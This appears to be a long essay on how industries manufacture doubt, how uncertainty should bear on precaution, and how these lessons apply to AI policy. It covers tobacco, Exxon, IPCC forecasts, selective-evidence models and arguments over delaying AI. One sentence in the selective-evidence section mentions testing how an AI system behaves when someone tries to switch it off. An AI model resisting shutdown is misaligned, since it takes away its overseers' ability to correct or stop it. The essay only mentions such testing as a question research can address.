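In 1969 marketing staff at Brown and Williamson wrote the most famous sentence in the tobacco archives, "Doubt is our product," in a proposal for advertisements that would print text in defence of smoking alongside the usual pictures. They thought doubt was the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind and to establish a controversy. SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* guesses that the main author was Robert Pittman, a brand marketing supervisor, because of a memo in which John Burgard, the executive vice president for sales and public relations, ordered the project. The company then tested such advertisements for its KOOL brand on focus groups.

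The objectives filed next to the proposal complicate the common reading of the sentence as a confession. They call the belief that smoking causes lung cancer a "false conviction" and the case against cigarettes the greatest libel in the history of free enterprise. The marketing men may have believed this. Either way, they needed only a controversy, not proof that cigarettes were safe.

Fred Panzer, a vice president of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying arm, was more candid in a 1972 memo to the institute's president. He praised the industry's holding strategy of nearly twenty years as brilliant, and SourceWatch's *Roper Proposal* quotes him describing it as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". In 2006, after a nine-month trial, a federal judge ruled that the companies had maintained an illegal racketeering enterprise. The U.S. District Court for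 the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2016) reports that more than 4,000 factual findings supported that ruling.

### What oil companies projected and what they published

Exxon began studying the greenhouse effect in the 1970s. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's Global Warming Projections* (2023), Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes compared the forecasts its scientists made or reported between 1977 and 2003 with the temperatures that followed. Depending on the method of comparison, 63 to 83 percent of the forecasts were accurate. On average, they predicted about 0.2 degrees Celsius of warming per decade, and they were as accurate as forecasts by university and government modellers.

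Exxon's scientists published some of this work in journals, and ExxonMobil cites those papers when it denies having misled anyone. In an earlier study, from 2017, Supran and Oreskes compared the company's scientific papers and internal documents with its paid opinion pieces in newspapers. About four-fifths of the papers and internal documents that took a position accepted that people were warming the planet, while about four-fifths of the newspaper pieces expressed doubt. Schneider had recommended backing every short public statement with longer work that carried the caveats. Exxon's longer work was sound, but its short statements contradicted it, and few newspaper readers would have looked up the journals.

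Supran later quoted several internal documents in testimony to the Senate Budget Committee. In 1988–89, around the time Schneider described his bind, Exxon set out to "emphasize the uncertainty" in conclusions about the enhanced greenhouse effect. In 1991 coal and electricity companies adopted the aim "Reposition global warming as theory (not fact)".

The fullest plan of this kind dates from April 1998, four months after governments agreed in Kyoto to cut emissions. Joe Walker of the American Petroleum Institute, the US oil industry's trade association, circulated a draft to a group called the Global Climate Science Communications Team. Walker's *Global Climate Science Communications Action Plan* (1998) lists thirteen contributors, including employees of Exxon, Chevron and the electricity firm Southern Company. Most of the rest came from lobby groups and think tanks. One contributor, Steve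 Milloy, represented a "sound science" coalition that the tobacco company Philip Morris had helped create.

The team openly argued that opponents had made the United States look selfish by focusing on the treaty's cost. It believed the country would have a stronger moral position if they could show that science did not support the treaty. The team had also seen a survey of 1,100 "informed Americans", in which 58 percent said they were more likely to oppose the treaty after being told that some scientists saw too little evidence of long-term climate change caused by people.

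The team wrote that victory would come when average citizens recognised uncertainties in climate science and this recognition became "conventional wisdom". It proposed a $600,000 media campaign, for which it would recruit and train five scientists who had no long history in the debate. A new data centre, with a budget of $5 million over at least two years, would brief Congress, pay for research and give grants for advocacy. Material for schools would "begin to erect a barrier" against later treaties. To measure progress, the team would count newspaper articles that raised doubts, talk-show appearances and letters to Congress, but it proposed no measure of whether the doubts were correct.

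Frank Luntz, a Republican pollster, gave his party's politicians similar advice in a 2002 memo. He wrote that voters, who believed scientists disagreed about global warming, would change their views if they came to think the question was settled. He therefore advised Republicans to keep the lack of scientific certainty at the centre of the debate. He also wrote that the scientific debate was closing against them but had not yet closed, so he was recommending an argument that he expected to lose. In 2019 he told a Senate committee that he had been wrong about climate change and asked people to stop using the memo.

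### How the argument works

In *Scientific Certainty Argumentation Methods* (2008), the sociologists William Freudenburg, Robert Gramling and Debra Davidson explain why this works so well. Most scientific findings are probabilistic and leave some ambiguity, so a company can postpone most regulation, often for decades, if it can persuade regulators to wait for unambiguous evidence. It doesn't have to win the scientific argument, because the outcome depends on which side gets the benefit of the doubt.

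In 1950, Wynder and Graham wrote that smoking could not be the only cause of lung cancer, because some non-smokers got it and many heavy smokers did not. The tobacco industry turned this true caveat into an objection in its literature. It asked how anyone could blame cigarettes if non-smokers also got lung cancer, although no researcher had ever said that smoking caused every case.

The companies then treated uncertainty about one part of the science as uncertainty about all of it. Nobody in the 1950s could say exactly how smoke made a healthy cell cancerous, and in 1958 the research committee told doctors that there were "too many unknowns" about lung cancer to give cigarettes a major part in causing it. But one can be quite sure that something does harm without knowing how. Walker's team did the same with climate change. Scientists disagreed about how fast and how far the planet would warm,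 and the team wrote that nobody knew for sure whether the climate was changing at all.

Companies then demanded proof. In 1953, Hahn said of the link between smoking and lung cancer, "The fact, of course, is that it has not been so proved." In 1956, Charles Cameron of the American Cancer Society asked what proof would satisfy people who made this argument. If they wanted a controlled experiment that gave human beings cancer, he hoped nobody would ever run it. He added that no one would have defended spinach if the same evidence had implicated it.

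The call for more research was the cleverest part because it did not sound like obstruction. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* describes how Hill persuaded the executives that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it. The committee spent most of its money on genetics, other environmental risks and the basic biology of cancer, and very little on what cigarettes do to smokers. Its executive secretary, W. T. Hoyt, came from Hill and Knowlton and had no scientific training. He wrote in 1955 that research and public relations should complement each other so that the public would eventually look to the committee for answers "rather than to others".

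Finally, the companies found scientists who disagreed and publicised their views. Newspaper stories about new findings typically carried a statement from the committee that the study was "merely" statistical. The committee's newsletter for doctors and dentists reached a circulation of more than 500,000. The companies thus turned epistemic uncertainty, a gap in knowledge about cancer, into consensus uncertainty, a quarrel among experts. Readers who know no biology can still recognise a quarrel, and may sensibly decide to wait until it is over. The survey question that Walker's team liked worked in the same way, since it told people only that "some scientists" had doubts.

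The European Environment Agency found that from the 1970s onward the tobacco industry used similar methods to defend second-hand smoke. It pointed out that companies are more likely than public health groups to be able to afford these methods.

The scientists probably would not have done better by hedging less. Anyone could see that some non-smokers died of lung cancer, and researchers who tried to hide it would have given the industry a scandal to exploit. It was better to state the caveat together with its limits. In 1957 a study group organised by four American health bodies wrote that the evidence established smoking as a cause of lung cancer "beyond reasonable doubt", and also that many details needed more research. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and five colleagues granted that the findings were not self-explanatory, but said that the information was sufficient for planning public health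 measures. Bradford Hill wrote in 1965 that the provisional nature of science does not give us "a freedom to ignore the knowledge we already have". These statements did not silence the committee, but they made it harder to quote the scientists' doubts without contradicting the scientists themselves.

### Sincere doubters

Some scientists the industry promoted believed what they said. R. A. Fisher, one of the founders of modern statistics, suspected that an inherited trait might incline people both to smoke and to develop cancer. Joseph Berkson, who ran the statistics unit at the Mayo Clinic, worried that hospital patients and volunteers did not represent the population. He also found it suspicious that smoking seemed to cause so many diseases.

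Brandt grants that Fisher and Berkson raised important questions. But an inherited trait could not easily explain why lung cancer had become common within a few decades. Cornfield and his colleagues answered Berkson's suspicion by noting that the great London fog of 1952 had raised the death rate from several causes, and nobody took this as evidence that the fog was harmless. Both men kept their views and eventually became paid consultants to the tobacco industry.

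Some sincere doubters change their minds. Graham, a heavy smoker, began his study sceptical of the link with cigarettes and accepted it when he saw the results, and Cameron later accepted it too. But some honest people are stubborn, so a better sign of sincerity is whether someone applies the same standard to evidence on both sides. The research committee dismissed one large study after another as mere statistics, then publicised a report that heavier-than-average smoking was "compatible with better-than-average mortality rates". Another sign is whether the research that doubters call for could settle the question they have raised, and most of the committee's research could not.

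The strongest evidence comes from comparing what people say in private with what they tell the public. Teague's review discredits the "Frank Statement", and Exxon's forecasts discredit the company's newspaper pieces. But outsiders can usually make this comparison only decades too late. Partly for this reason, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) concludes from the history of consumer products and energy that independent parties should verify AI companies' safety claims.

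A doubt counts as manufactured because of the campaign behind it, which says little about whether the argument is sound. Fisher's hypothesis deserved an answer no matter who paid to reprint it. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway follow a few eminent physicists through disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate. One of them, Frederick Seitz, had been president of the US National Academy of Sciences. He later helped R.J. Reynolds distribute research money and co-founded the Marshall Institute, which sent a representative to Walker's team. Oreskes and Conway think these men acted mainly from a Cold War fear that environmental regulation would lead to socialism. If so, they may have been sincere in their politics and still held the science to a standard that no evidence could meet. *Social Studies of Science and denialism* draws on this history to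 describe tobacco's methods as a playbook for other industries. It is fair to say that the organisers followed a playbook, but saying the same of everyone who doubts a danger is a way of avoiding their arguments.

### What the documents leave open

Papers like these are excellent evidence of what people intended but poor evidence of whether it worked. Walker's plan was a draft, and his covering note shows that the team was still looking for a "plan champion" to take it to possible funders. The plan also became public almost at once, and the Congressional Record (1998) for 27 April contains a speech in the House of Representatives attacking it. The Senate had already voted 95 to 0 the previous July against any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. The United States might well have stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol even without Walker's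 plan.

The same problem arises with tobacco. Nicotine is addictive, cigarette advertising was everywhere, and smokers had their own reasons to welcome doubt, so nobody can know how many more people would have quit without Hill and Knowlton's work in the 1950s. Klepper (2022), reporting for the Associated Press, attributes the large number of Americans who still dismiss climate science "in part" to the fossil fuel companies' campaign. That seems right, but no document can show how large that part was.

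The public sees a selection of the documents, because litigants and campaigners searched enormous archives for the most damaging pages. The Center for International Environmental Law's *Smoke and Fumes* (2017), which argues for holding oil companies legally accountable, opens with the lines about victory from Walker's plan and attributes them only to the American Petroleum Institute. Someone who read only the epigraph would not know that the lines come from a draft that still needed funding.

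### The sea-level range of 2007

Climate scientists knew that opponents were waiting for their mistakes. An exaggerated forecast would make headlines for years, while an understated one might go unnoticed until seas rose more than predicted. This may have made scientists too cautious.

The most often cited case is the IPCC's Fourth Assessment Report of 2007, which gave a range of 18 to 59 centimetres for sea level rise by the 2090s across its emissions scenarios. The range allowed for ice flowing off Greenland and Antarctica at the speed measured between 1993 and 2003, but not for any further acceleration. Some glaciers had recently sped up, and no model could yet reproduce how. The report disclosed the omission. It said that the upper figures would increase by 10 to 20 centimetres if the ice flow grew in step with temperature, and that too little was known to give an upper bound.

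The previous report, from 2001, had given a top figure of 88 centimetres. The new report treated uncertainty differently and left out the least understood part, so a reader comparing the two headline numbers could easily conclude, wrongly, that the worst case had shrunk by a third.

The caveat here was the most alarming part, although Schneider described caveats as weakening a warning. Readers who skipped it came away too reassured, because the neat range showed technical uncertainty but hid epistemic uncertainty. The IPCC handled this better in 2021. For very high emissions, it gave coastal planners two figures they can use: a likely rise of 63 to 101 centimetres by 2100, and a rise approaching two metres, which it could not rule out because the behaviour of the ice sheets was so uncertain.

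### Reticence, drama and seepage

James Hansen thought the problem went beyond one report. In *Scientific Reticence and Sea Level Rise* (2007), he recalled that a lawyer for car manufacturers challenged him during a lawsuit to name one glaciologist who publicly agreed that the sea was likely to rise by more than a metre this century if emissions kept growing. He could not think of one on the spot, although experts had privately told him they were deeply concerned. He suggested that scientists worry more about crying wolf than about staying silent because the embarrassment of a false alarm comes sooner.

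Hansen then gave an example of what his colleagues might be missing. Suppose the ice sheets add one centimetre to sea level between 2005 and 2015, and the amount doubles every decade. The nine decades to 2095 then contribute 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 256 centimetres, or about five metres in total. He admitted that he could not prove the ten-year doubling time, and the total depends heavily on it. If the rate doubles every twenty years instead, the total is about half a metre. So far the ice sheets' contribution has not grown as fast as a ten-year doubling would require. The example shows both why a steady trend may be a bad guide and why glaciologists were reluctant to commit to a number.

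Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and two colleagues gave the tendency a name in *Climate Change Prediction: Erring on the Side of Least Drama?* (2013). They argued that scientists value restraint and detachment, and therefore demand more evidence for a dramatic conclusion than for a dull one. If this is right, scientists are making the kind of value judgement that Rudner described, but in the wrong direction, because they guard more against false alarms, which would be the safer mistake. They may not notice they are doing this, because their caution feels to them like objectivity.

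Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues proposed in *Seepage* (2015) that pressure from outside science affects how scientists describe their findings. The planet's surface warmed more slowly for some years after 1998, and opponents of climate policy claimed that global warming had stopped. Scientists began to write about a "pause" or "hiatus" themselves, although *Seepage* argues that the fluctuation was not unusual. The paper suggests that scientists may soften their statements to avoid confirming the stereotype of the alarmist, and that a loud minority may make them think doubt is more common than it is.

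This claim is plausible about the vocabulary, since "pause" suggests that warming had stopped, but less convincing about the research. *Making Sense of the Early-2000s Warming Slowdown* (2016), by John Fyfe and others, maintained that the slowdown was real and worth explaining. Fyfe's co-authors included Michael Mann and Schneider's old colleague Benjamin Santer, neither of them a climate sceptic. Scientists would want to understand a gap between models and measurements even if they had no opponents.

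### The case that scientists exaggerate

Climate scientists have also erred in the other direction. The IPCC's Fourth Assessment, which understated sea-level rise, also stated that the Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. This claim had no proper scientific basis, and the IPCC expressed regret for it in 2010. In *Climate Science and the Uncertainty Monster* (2011), Judith Curry and Peter Webster accused the panel of general overconfidence, which they attributed partly to a procedure that pushes authors towards agreement. Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters (2020) criticised colleagues who presented the highest emissions scenario as "business as usual" when it had become unlikely. Both accept the need to cut emissions, so their criticism is hard to attribute to politics.

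In *The best case for worst case scenarios*, the climate modeller Gavin Schmidt (2019) doubts that scientists as a group lean towards caution. He thinks the sea-level case shows that researchers prefer what they can calculate to what they can only describe, not that they fear drama. He also cites scientists who readily made dramatic predictions, including some who predicted imminent global cooling in 2008 and others who extended a curve in the 2010s to predict the imminent loss of Arctic sea ice. Schmidt was among the critics of the sea-ice forecasts, and he says they objected to the lack of a physical basis, not to the drama. He had himself helped to make a dramatic forecast of Arctic ozone loss in 2005, and that forecast turned out well.

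Schmidt is right that the examples do not prove a motive. But a reader commenting as Stefan, who wrote as a fellow climate scientist, made a good case that bold forecasters are exceptions because colleagues ridicule them and the public attacks them, and that a report many people must agree on drifts towards whatever nobody objects to. Another commenter, Urs Neu, pointed out that habitually leaving out what scientists cannot model biases a worst-case estimate even if nobody is afraid. For someone planning a sea wall, it makes little difference whether scientists left out the ice because of caution or method. Both sides also have too few cases to show which way a whole profession leans, since each relies on a handful of forecasts it picked itself to show that scientists predict too little or too much.

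### The reverse bind

Schmidt also considers a third reason scientists might keep quiet about the worst cases. Some research suggests that fear does little to engage people with slow, chronic problems and that they need hope. A scientist who believes this may play down the danger to win support for measures against it. Schmidt calls this a "reverse double ethical bind". In the bind Schneider described, scientists feel pressure to leave out their doubts, rather than the worst cases, in order to be heard.

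He is not persuaded that many scientists behave this way. They would have to believe that playing down the danger motivates people more than the truth does, and that doing so is worth losing credibility if the public finds out. Those who speak hopefully would also have to be faking their hope. He finds little evidence for any of this. His point about credibility is the strongest, since scientists who exaggerate the danger run the same risk.

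The reverse bind reveals a weakness in any policy of adjusting honesty to its expected effect. Two speakers can want the same laws and have read the same science, yet one omits the doubts and the other omits the worst case, because they have made opposite guesses about what will put the audience off. As Schmidt observes, nobody knows for certain what effect a scientist's public statements will have. A bold claim may widen what politicians will discuss, or it may provoke a backlash that closes the discussion, and he thinks both have happened.

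Among the worst-case climate scenarios, Schmidt rules out a sudden release of Arctic methane large enough to seriously change the global climate, because there is not enough methane and the Arctic has been warmer before without such a release. He still considers surprises possible from the West Antarctic ice sheet, ocean circulation, and societies that break down under the strain.

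## Mathematical models of selective evidence and of acting under uncertainty

Company papers cannot show how much difference the tobacco campaign made, but a mathematical model can isolate a single cause. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) uses one to test whether a company could mislead careful people using only genuine results.

### How true results can mislead

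The scientists in the model choose between two actions, such as an old treatment and a new one. They all know that action A works half the time. Action B works slightly more often, but the scientists know only that it is either better or worse than A by the same small margin. Each scientist starts with a random degree of confidence that B is better. In every round, those who think B is probably better try it a fixed number of times, while the others use A and learn nothing new about B from their own work. They share results with some or all of their colleagues, and everyone updates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

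The model also includes policymakers, who run no trials. They begin sceptical of B, with a confidence between zero and 50 percent, and update by the same rule on results from the scientists they listen to. A propagandist who wants the policymakers to prefer A reads every scientist's results and passes on only those in which B did badly, a tactic called selective sharing. Nobody fakes data or runs a bad study, and the propagandist never influences the scientists.

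Suppose B works 60 percent of the time and each study consists of ten trials. Six successes, the average result, are 2.25 times as likely if B works 60 percent of the time as if it works only 40 percent. Such a study raises a policymaker's confidence in B from 25 to about 43 percent. But about 17 percent of ten-trial studies have fewer than five successes by chance. Four successes are as strong evidence against B as six are for it, so a policymaker who hears of both studies returns to 25 percent.

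If ten scientists each run one study of B per round, the propagandist will find one or two misleading results to pass on in an average round. A policymaker who listens to only two scientists will tend to lose confidence in B, while one who listens to three will tend to gain it. With twenty scientists, the propagandist has twice as many misleading results to share, and a policymaker must listen to five scientists before confidence in B tends to rise. More research can therefore leave the public worse informed if people follow no more of it than before.

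Weatherall and colleagues ran each version of the simulation a thousand times, with between 4 and 50 scientists, and checked what policymakers believed once every scientist was more than 99 percent sure of the truth. The policymakers lagged only slightly behind when there was no propagandist, but were often nearly certain of the falsehood when there was one. They did better if they listened to a larger share of the scientists or if B was much better than A. Large studies also helped, because few of them gave the wrong result. A long debate can keep scientists from settling too early on a mistake, but it also gives a successful propagandist more time to mislead policymakers.

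### Many small studies

The tobacco companies also paid for research of their own. In a second version of the model, the propagandist runs honest trials of B and publishes only the studies that come out against it, a tactic called biased production. The best approach is to divide the work into the smallest possible pieces. If B works 60 percent of the time, a company that can afford 100 trials has choices like these:

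| How the company divides 100 trials | Chance that any one study misleads | Chance of at least one misleading study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 study of 100 trials | 2% | 2% |
| 2 studies of 50 trials | 6% | 11% |
| 5 studies of 20 trials | 13% | 49% |
| 10 studies of 10 trials | 17% | 84% |

Together, the ten small studies are as informative as the large one. They will show about 60 successes in 100 trials, which would leave almost no doubt that B is better. But the company can publish only the one or two in which B happened to do badly. It could even run a hundred studies of one trial each and publish the forty or so failures, so that B would seem never to work. A real audience wouldn't take a one-trial study seriously, so a company has to make its studies much larger than that.

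Selective sharing is still often the better tactic for a company. When a large scientific community works on a hard problem, independent researchers produce misleading results at no cost to the company. A company can also fund sound research that happens to suit it. The tobacco industry's research committee supported Wilhelm Hueper, whose work showed convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer and helped the industry draw attention away from cigarettes.

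### Balanced journalists

From 1949 to 1987, the US Fairness Doctrine required broadcasters to present controversial subjects in a balanced way. To study its effects, Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist with a journalist who is the policymakers' only source. Each round, the journalist reports one result in favour of B and one in favour of A, reusing an old result when either side has no new one.

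The policymakers approached the truth much more slowly than when the journalist reported everything, and often more slowly than when the journalist picked two results at random. They still reached it. Because B is better, the results in its favour are stronger on average than the results against it, so even a balanced selection tends to favour B. Like a propagandist who is losing, the journalist delays the policymakers without changing their final conclusion, which may be enough for a company that profits from every year of delay.

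### What the model leaves out

The policymakers are rational in a narrow sense, in that they update correctly on each result but never consider why they are seeing it. If they knew that there had been ten studies and that the propagandist had passed on every one unfavourable to B, receiving only two would reassure them, because about six should have been unfavourable if B were really worse than A. Weatherall and colleagues suggest that policymakers might learn to correct for filtered evidence in this way, but warn that some reasonable-looking rules for discounting unreliable sources can leave a community permanently divided.

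The policymakers may also count a study twice, once from the scientist and again from the propagandist. Removing this feature weakened the propagandist but did not change the general pattern. More importantly, the model shows that selective evidence can mislead policymakers who have no political party or donors and do not smoke. This makes it more plausible that the industry's campaign delayed action on smoking, but the model cannot show how long the delay was.

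The model's policymakers already give a small study appropriately little weight, so a scientist who hedged by stressing that ten trials are few would not protect them from selective evidence. They need to know how many other studies there were and who picked out this one, and even an honest caveat about a single result does not provide that information.

The propagandist in the model need not be a company or favour inaction. An AI risk communicator who searches hundreds of tests of AI systems and reports only the few alarming results misleads people in the same way. But the model applies only to questions that researchers can test repeatedly, so it can cover how an AI system behaves when someone tries to switch it off but not whether AI will cause human extinction.

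### When to act on a probability

In the model, policymakers back whichever action they think is better, so the propagandist has to keep them less than 50 percent confident that the action it opposes is the better one. The real campaigns only needed to persuade people that nobody should act while the question was open.

A simple rule shows what is wrong with that inference. Let *p* be the probability of a harm, *L* the loss that acting would avoid, and *C* the cost of acting. Doing nothing loses *p* × *L* on average, so acting is worthwhile if *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, or if *p* is greater than *C*/*L*. If a precaution costs $1 billion and would prevent a loss of $50 billion, the threshold is 2 percent. Someone who puts the chance of harm at 5 percent should therefore pay for the precaution, even though they think the harm probably won't happen. This arithmetic underlies inductive risk,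 the idea that how much evidence to demand depends on how bad a mistake would be.

*L* includes only the loss that the action would avoid. If the precaution prevents half the damage, the threshold doubles to 4 percent. An argument for regulating AI can therefore fail even if the danger is real, for example because the law would bind careful companies and miss reckless ones.

The rule also shows when a disagreement matters. Suppose one researcher puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2 percent and another at 20 percent. Both should support a measure with a threshold of 1 percent and reject one with a threshold of 30 percent. They need to settle their disagreement only if the threshold lies between their estimates. Objecting that the risk is uncertain doesn't establish whether its probability is above or below the threshold.

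When the loss is as large as human extinction, *C*/*L* is so small that even a made-up probability exceeds it. The rule is therefore useful only if there is some reason to believe the estimate of *p*.

### Why uncertainty makes warming more costly

The threshold rule implies that uncertainty is no excuse for inaction. In *Scientific uncertainty and climate change*, Lewandowsky, Risbey and colleagues (2014) go further and argue that greater uncertainty about warming is a reason for greater concern. Their argument depends on an assumption economists generally make, that each additional degree of warming does more harm than the one before. A graph of damage against temperature is then convex, meaning that it curves upwards.

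Suppose damage equals the square of the warming. If we know that the planet will warm by 3 degrees, the damage is 9. If there is an even chance of 1 degree or 5, the average warming is still 3 degrees, but the damage is either 1 or 25, which averages 13. Warming of 5 degrees instead of 3 adds 16 to the damage, while warming of 1 degree subtracts only 8. By Jensen's inequality, spreading out the possibilities around the same average raises the average damage for every convex damage curve.

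Lewandowsky and colleagues simulated this with thousands of possible values for how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles, keeping the average at about 3 degrees. Widening the spread fivefold, from a standard deviation of half a degree to 2.5 degrees, raised the average damage from 9.27 to 14.83. The chance of more than 5 degrees of warming rose from less than a tenth of a percent to 14.5 percent. The chance of less than 2 degrees also rose, to more than 40 percent, so a sceptic could truthfully say that uncertainty had made a mild outcome much more likely. Average damage still increased because the severe outcomes added more damage than the mild ones avoided.

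They also make an argument about flood defences that does not depend on the damage curve. If planners are sure the sea will rise by half a metre, they need to raise a sea wall by half a metre to keep the risk of flooding the same. If they expect the same rise but with a realistic amount of uncertainty, they need to raise the wall by about a metre. A planner who had only the IPCC's neat range from 2007 could easily have built too low.

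The paper concludes that "any appeal to uncertainty" should make people more concerned about unchecked warming. That is too strong, because the argument holds average warming fixed, and many sceptics dispute the average. Suppose damage is the square of warming, and we go from expecting exactly 3 degrees to expecting either 1 or 3 with equal chances. We are now less certain, but the average damage has fallen from 9 to 5. The argument answers people who accept the best estimate and cite the error bars as a reason to relax. Answering people who think the best estimate is too high requires defending the estimate.

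The cost of prevention may also be convex. Pindyck (2006) notes in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics* that the first cuts in pollution can be cheap and the last ones extremely expensive. Uncertainty about how far emissions must fall therefore raises the expected cost of the policy as well as the expected damage.

### When the loss either happens or does not

The climate argument that we should worry more the less we know does not carry over to extinction, the outcome that AI risk communicators fear most. Extinction does not come in degrees, so the expected loss is proportional to its probability. If we set the loss at 100, a 10 percent probability gives an expected loss of 10. If we don't know the probability, but it is equally likely to be 1 percent or 19 percent, the expected loss is either 1 or 19, and the average is again 10.

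The same is true of disagreement among experts. Lewandowsky and colleagues, again holding the average fixed, show that if experts differ more about the chance of passing some dangerous temperature, that chance is more likely to be very high and also more likely to be very low. If passing that temperature caused one fixed loss, more disagreement would not change the expected loss.

If a danger builds up month by month, uncertainty about its size can reduce the probability of catastrophe. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) adds up the monthly risk into a total hazard *H*, so the probability of catastrophe is 1 − *e*^(−*H*). A hazard of 1.39 gives a probability of 75 percent. If the hazard is equally likely to be zero or 2.77, the average is still about 1.39, but the probability is only 47 percent. It is lower because humanity can permanently lose control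 of AI only once, so extra hazard adds little when catastrophe is already nearly certain.

Uncertainty raises the expected loss in some cases. AI could do damage of many sizes, from a brief power cut to the collapse of a country's economy. If the damage grows faster than the abilities of the systems that cause it, uncertainty about those abilities raises the expected damage, by the convex argument. Doubt about one's own reasoning should also raise a very low estimate of risk. Suppose a researcher puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand but admits a 10 percent chance of having misunderstood the problem, in which case the risk would be one in ten. The overall estimate should then be about 1.1 percent, eleven times the original figure. The same doubt should lower the estimate of someone who is 99 percent sure of catastrophe.

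An AI risk communicator can therefore say honestly that uncertainty doesn't make the danger small. To say that uncertainty itself makes the danger greater, they need a further argument, either about how damage grows or about why the average estimate is too low.

### What waiting can buy

Delay can also be reasonable. Suppose a precaution costs 10, with no refund, and would prevent a loss of 100 that has a 20 percent chance of happening. The expected loss is 20, which is more than the precaution costs, so acting is justified under the threshold rule. But suppose a year of research would reveal for certain whether the danger is real, and the precaution would work just as well then. Waiting would cost only 2 on average, because there is an 80 percent chance that the precaution won't be needed.

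If a real danger has more than a 44 percent chance of striking, or becoming unstoppable, before the year is over, the average cost of waiting is more than 10, and it is better to act now. Waiting also has little value if the research is unlikely to settle anything. It takes about fifty summers to tell Schneider's loaded dice from fair ones, and greenhouse gases accumulate in the meantime.

Pindyck describes two opposing kinds of irreversibility. A power company cannot recover the money it spends on equipment to clean its smoke, which favours waiting until we know whether the equipment is needed. Greenhouse gases stay in the air for a long time and extinction is permanent, which favours acting before we know. Conventional cost-benefit analysis overlooks both effects. Both grow when uncertainty is greater and when people expect to resolve it soon, so neither uncertainty nor irreversibility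 alone determines whether to act or wait, and Pindyck offers no general formula for deciding.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a paper about when firms should adopt AI, adds that waiting counts as an option only if one has a credible right to act later and a limit on what one can lose in the meantime. The tobacco industry's call for more research met neither condition, since the industry never named a result that would have led it to concede, and smokers were dying during the delay.

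### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

In the debate on AI, companies that oppose a new law want governments to wait, while people who fear a catastrophe want companies to wait. Both sides can cite the value of information, but which argument is stronger depends on how that information arrives.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that evidence about a new technology's danger arrives with time. In their model, the technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and some industries that have adopted it may then be unable to stop using it. The longer society goes without a disaster, the less likely it becomes that one is coming. The best policy is therefore to adopt the technology gradually, even for a planner who is not averse to risk. If the possible damage is large, a technology that improves faster generally calls for slower adoption,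 because the damage would grow with its abilities.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that people discover harms only by using the technology. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods and, if it proves harmful, does damage of 10 in each. The second period counts nine-tenths as much as the first. Without any learning, full adoption is worthwhile if the chance of harm is below 10 percent. If people learn by using AI and can stop when they find harm, the limit under Gans's payoff formula rises to about 17 percent, because early use also tests whether AI is harmful. If they cannot stop, the limit for full adoption falls to about 5.5 percent, and at a 10 percent chance of harm it is best to start with half adoption.

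Gans has in mind harms such as job losses and misinformation, which people can notice and respond to. His case for faster adoption does not extend to systems that might cause extinction, because nobody would survive to learn from it, but it still applies to weaker systems if their failures reveal something about the stronger ones.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine both ways of learning. They consider a regulator who does not know what an AI company has learned privately, or how far it ignores harm to others. The policy with the best worst-case result is a cap on how far the technology may advance in each period, which the regulator adjusts as news comes in. Holding back now preserves the option of stopping later. The proof does not determine how high the cap should be.

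They also judge that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments now seems premature, because by the time they wrote, in June 2026, more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal from them. The point about learning is a good one, but the point about harm is weaker. Whether a pause was sensible depends on the odds of disaster in 2023, and the absence of a disaster since then is only partial evidence of those odds.

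Delay can also give researchers time to reduce the danger. Gan points out that how much a month of delay helps depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. In one scenario, a laboratory must make its final system 57 times less dangerous to meet a limit on monthly risk. If all its computing power goes to safety research and the danger halves every 2.9 months, this takes about 17 months. If the research is half as productive, it takes about 34 months. The scenario allows only 30 months for all development, including a year's delay, before a rival might catch up. These figures rest on the judgements of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, and on Gan's assumptions, so they are an illustration rather than a forecast.

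### The benefits that delay gives up

The discussion so far has treated the losses from precaution as known. But slowing AI would also give up benefits that are as uncertain as its dangers, some of them permanently. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) notes that about 170,000 people die every day. If superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could cure disease and ageing, then people who die during a delay would permanently lose the chance to benefit. He compares humanity to a heart patient deciding whether to have a risky operation when refusing it is also dangerous.

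In his simplest calculation, Bostrom assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average and would have 1,400 with the help of superintelligence. Launching it immediately would then raise their life expectancy unless the chance that it killed everyone was above 97 percent, since 3 percent of 1,400 years is about 40 years. This limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure, and would fall to 33 percent if superintelligence added only 20 years. The calculation also leaves out everyone not yet born, and counts one person's thousand extra years as fair compensation for the early deaths of many others.

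In *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom finds that if safety improves with time, the best policy is often to delay launch, though usually by less than ten years. If safety improves very slowly, an early launch can be better because waiting achieves little. In an online discussion of the paper, a critic feared that people would quote it as a case for speeding up. Bostrom replied that he was examining one moral perspective, which he would not endorse all things considered.

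His argument does show that delay is not harmless. Anyone who invokes irreversible harm has to count the irreversible losses from pausing as well as those from proceeding. But a society that has paused can still change its mind next year and help everyone alive then, which is impossible after extinction. The value of that option depends on what people do with the year. An AI risk communicator who asks for a pause should therefore say what researchers could learn or build in that time, and what result would justify ending the pause.

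## The policy record: uncertainty as an argument against AI regulation

In 2024 the California legislature passed a bill to prevent catastrophes caused by AI, and much of the fight over it was about evidence. Many opponents said that nobody yet understood the dangers of AI well enough to write binding rules, though they did not deny that it might be dangerous. Officials, investors and academics made versions of this argument that vary considerably in strength.

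### SB 1047

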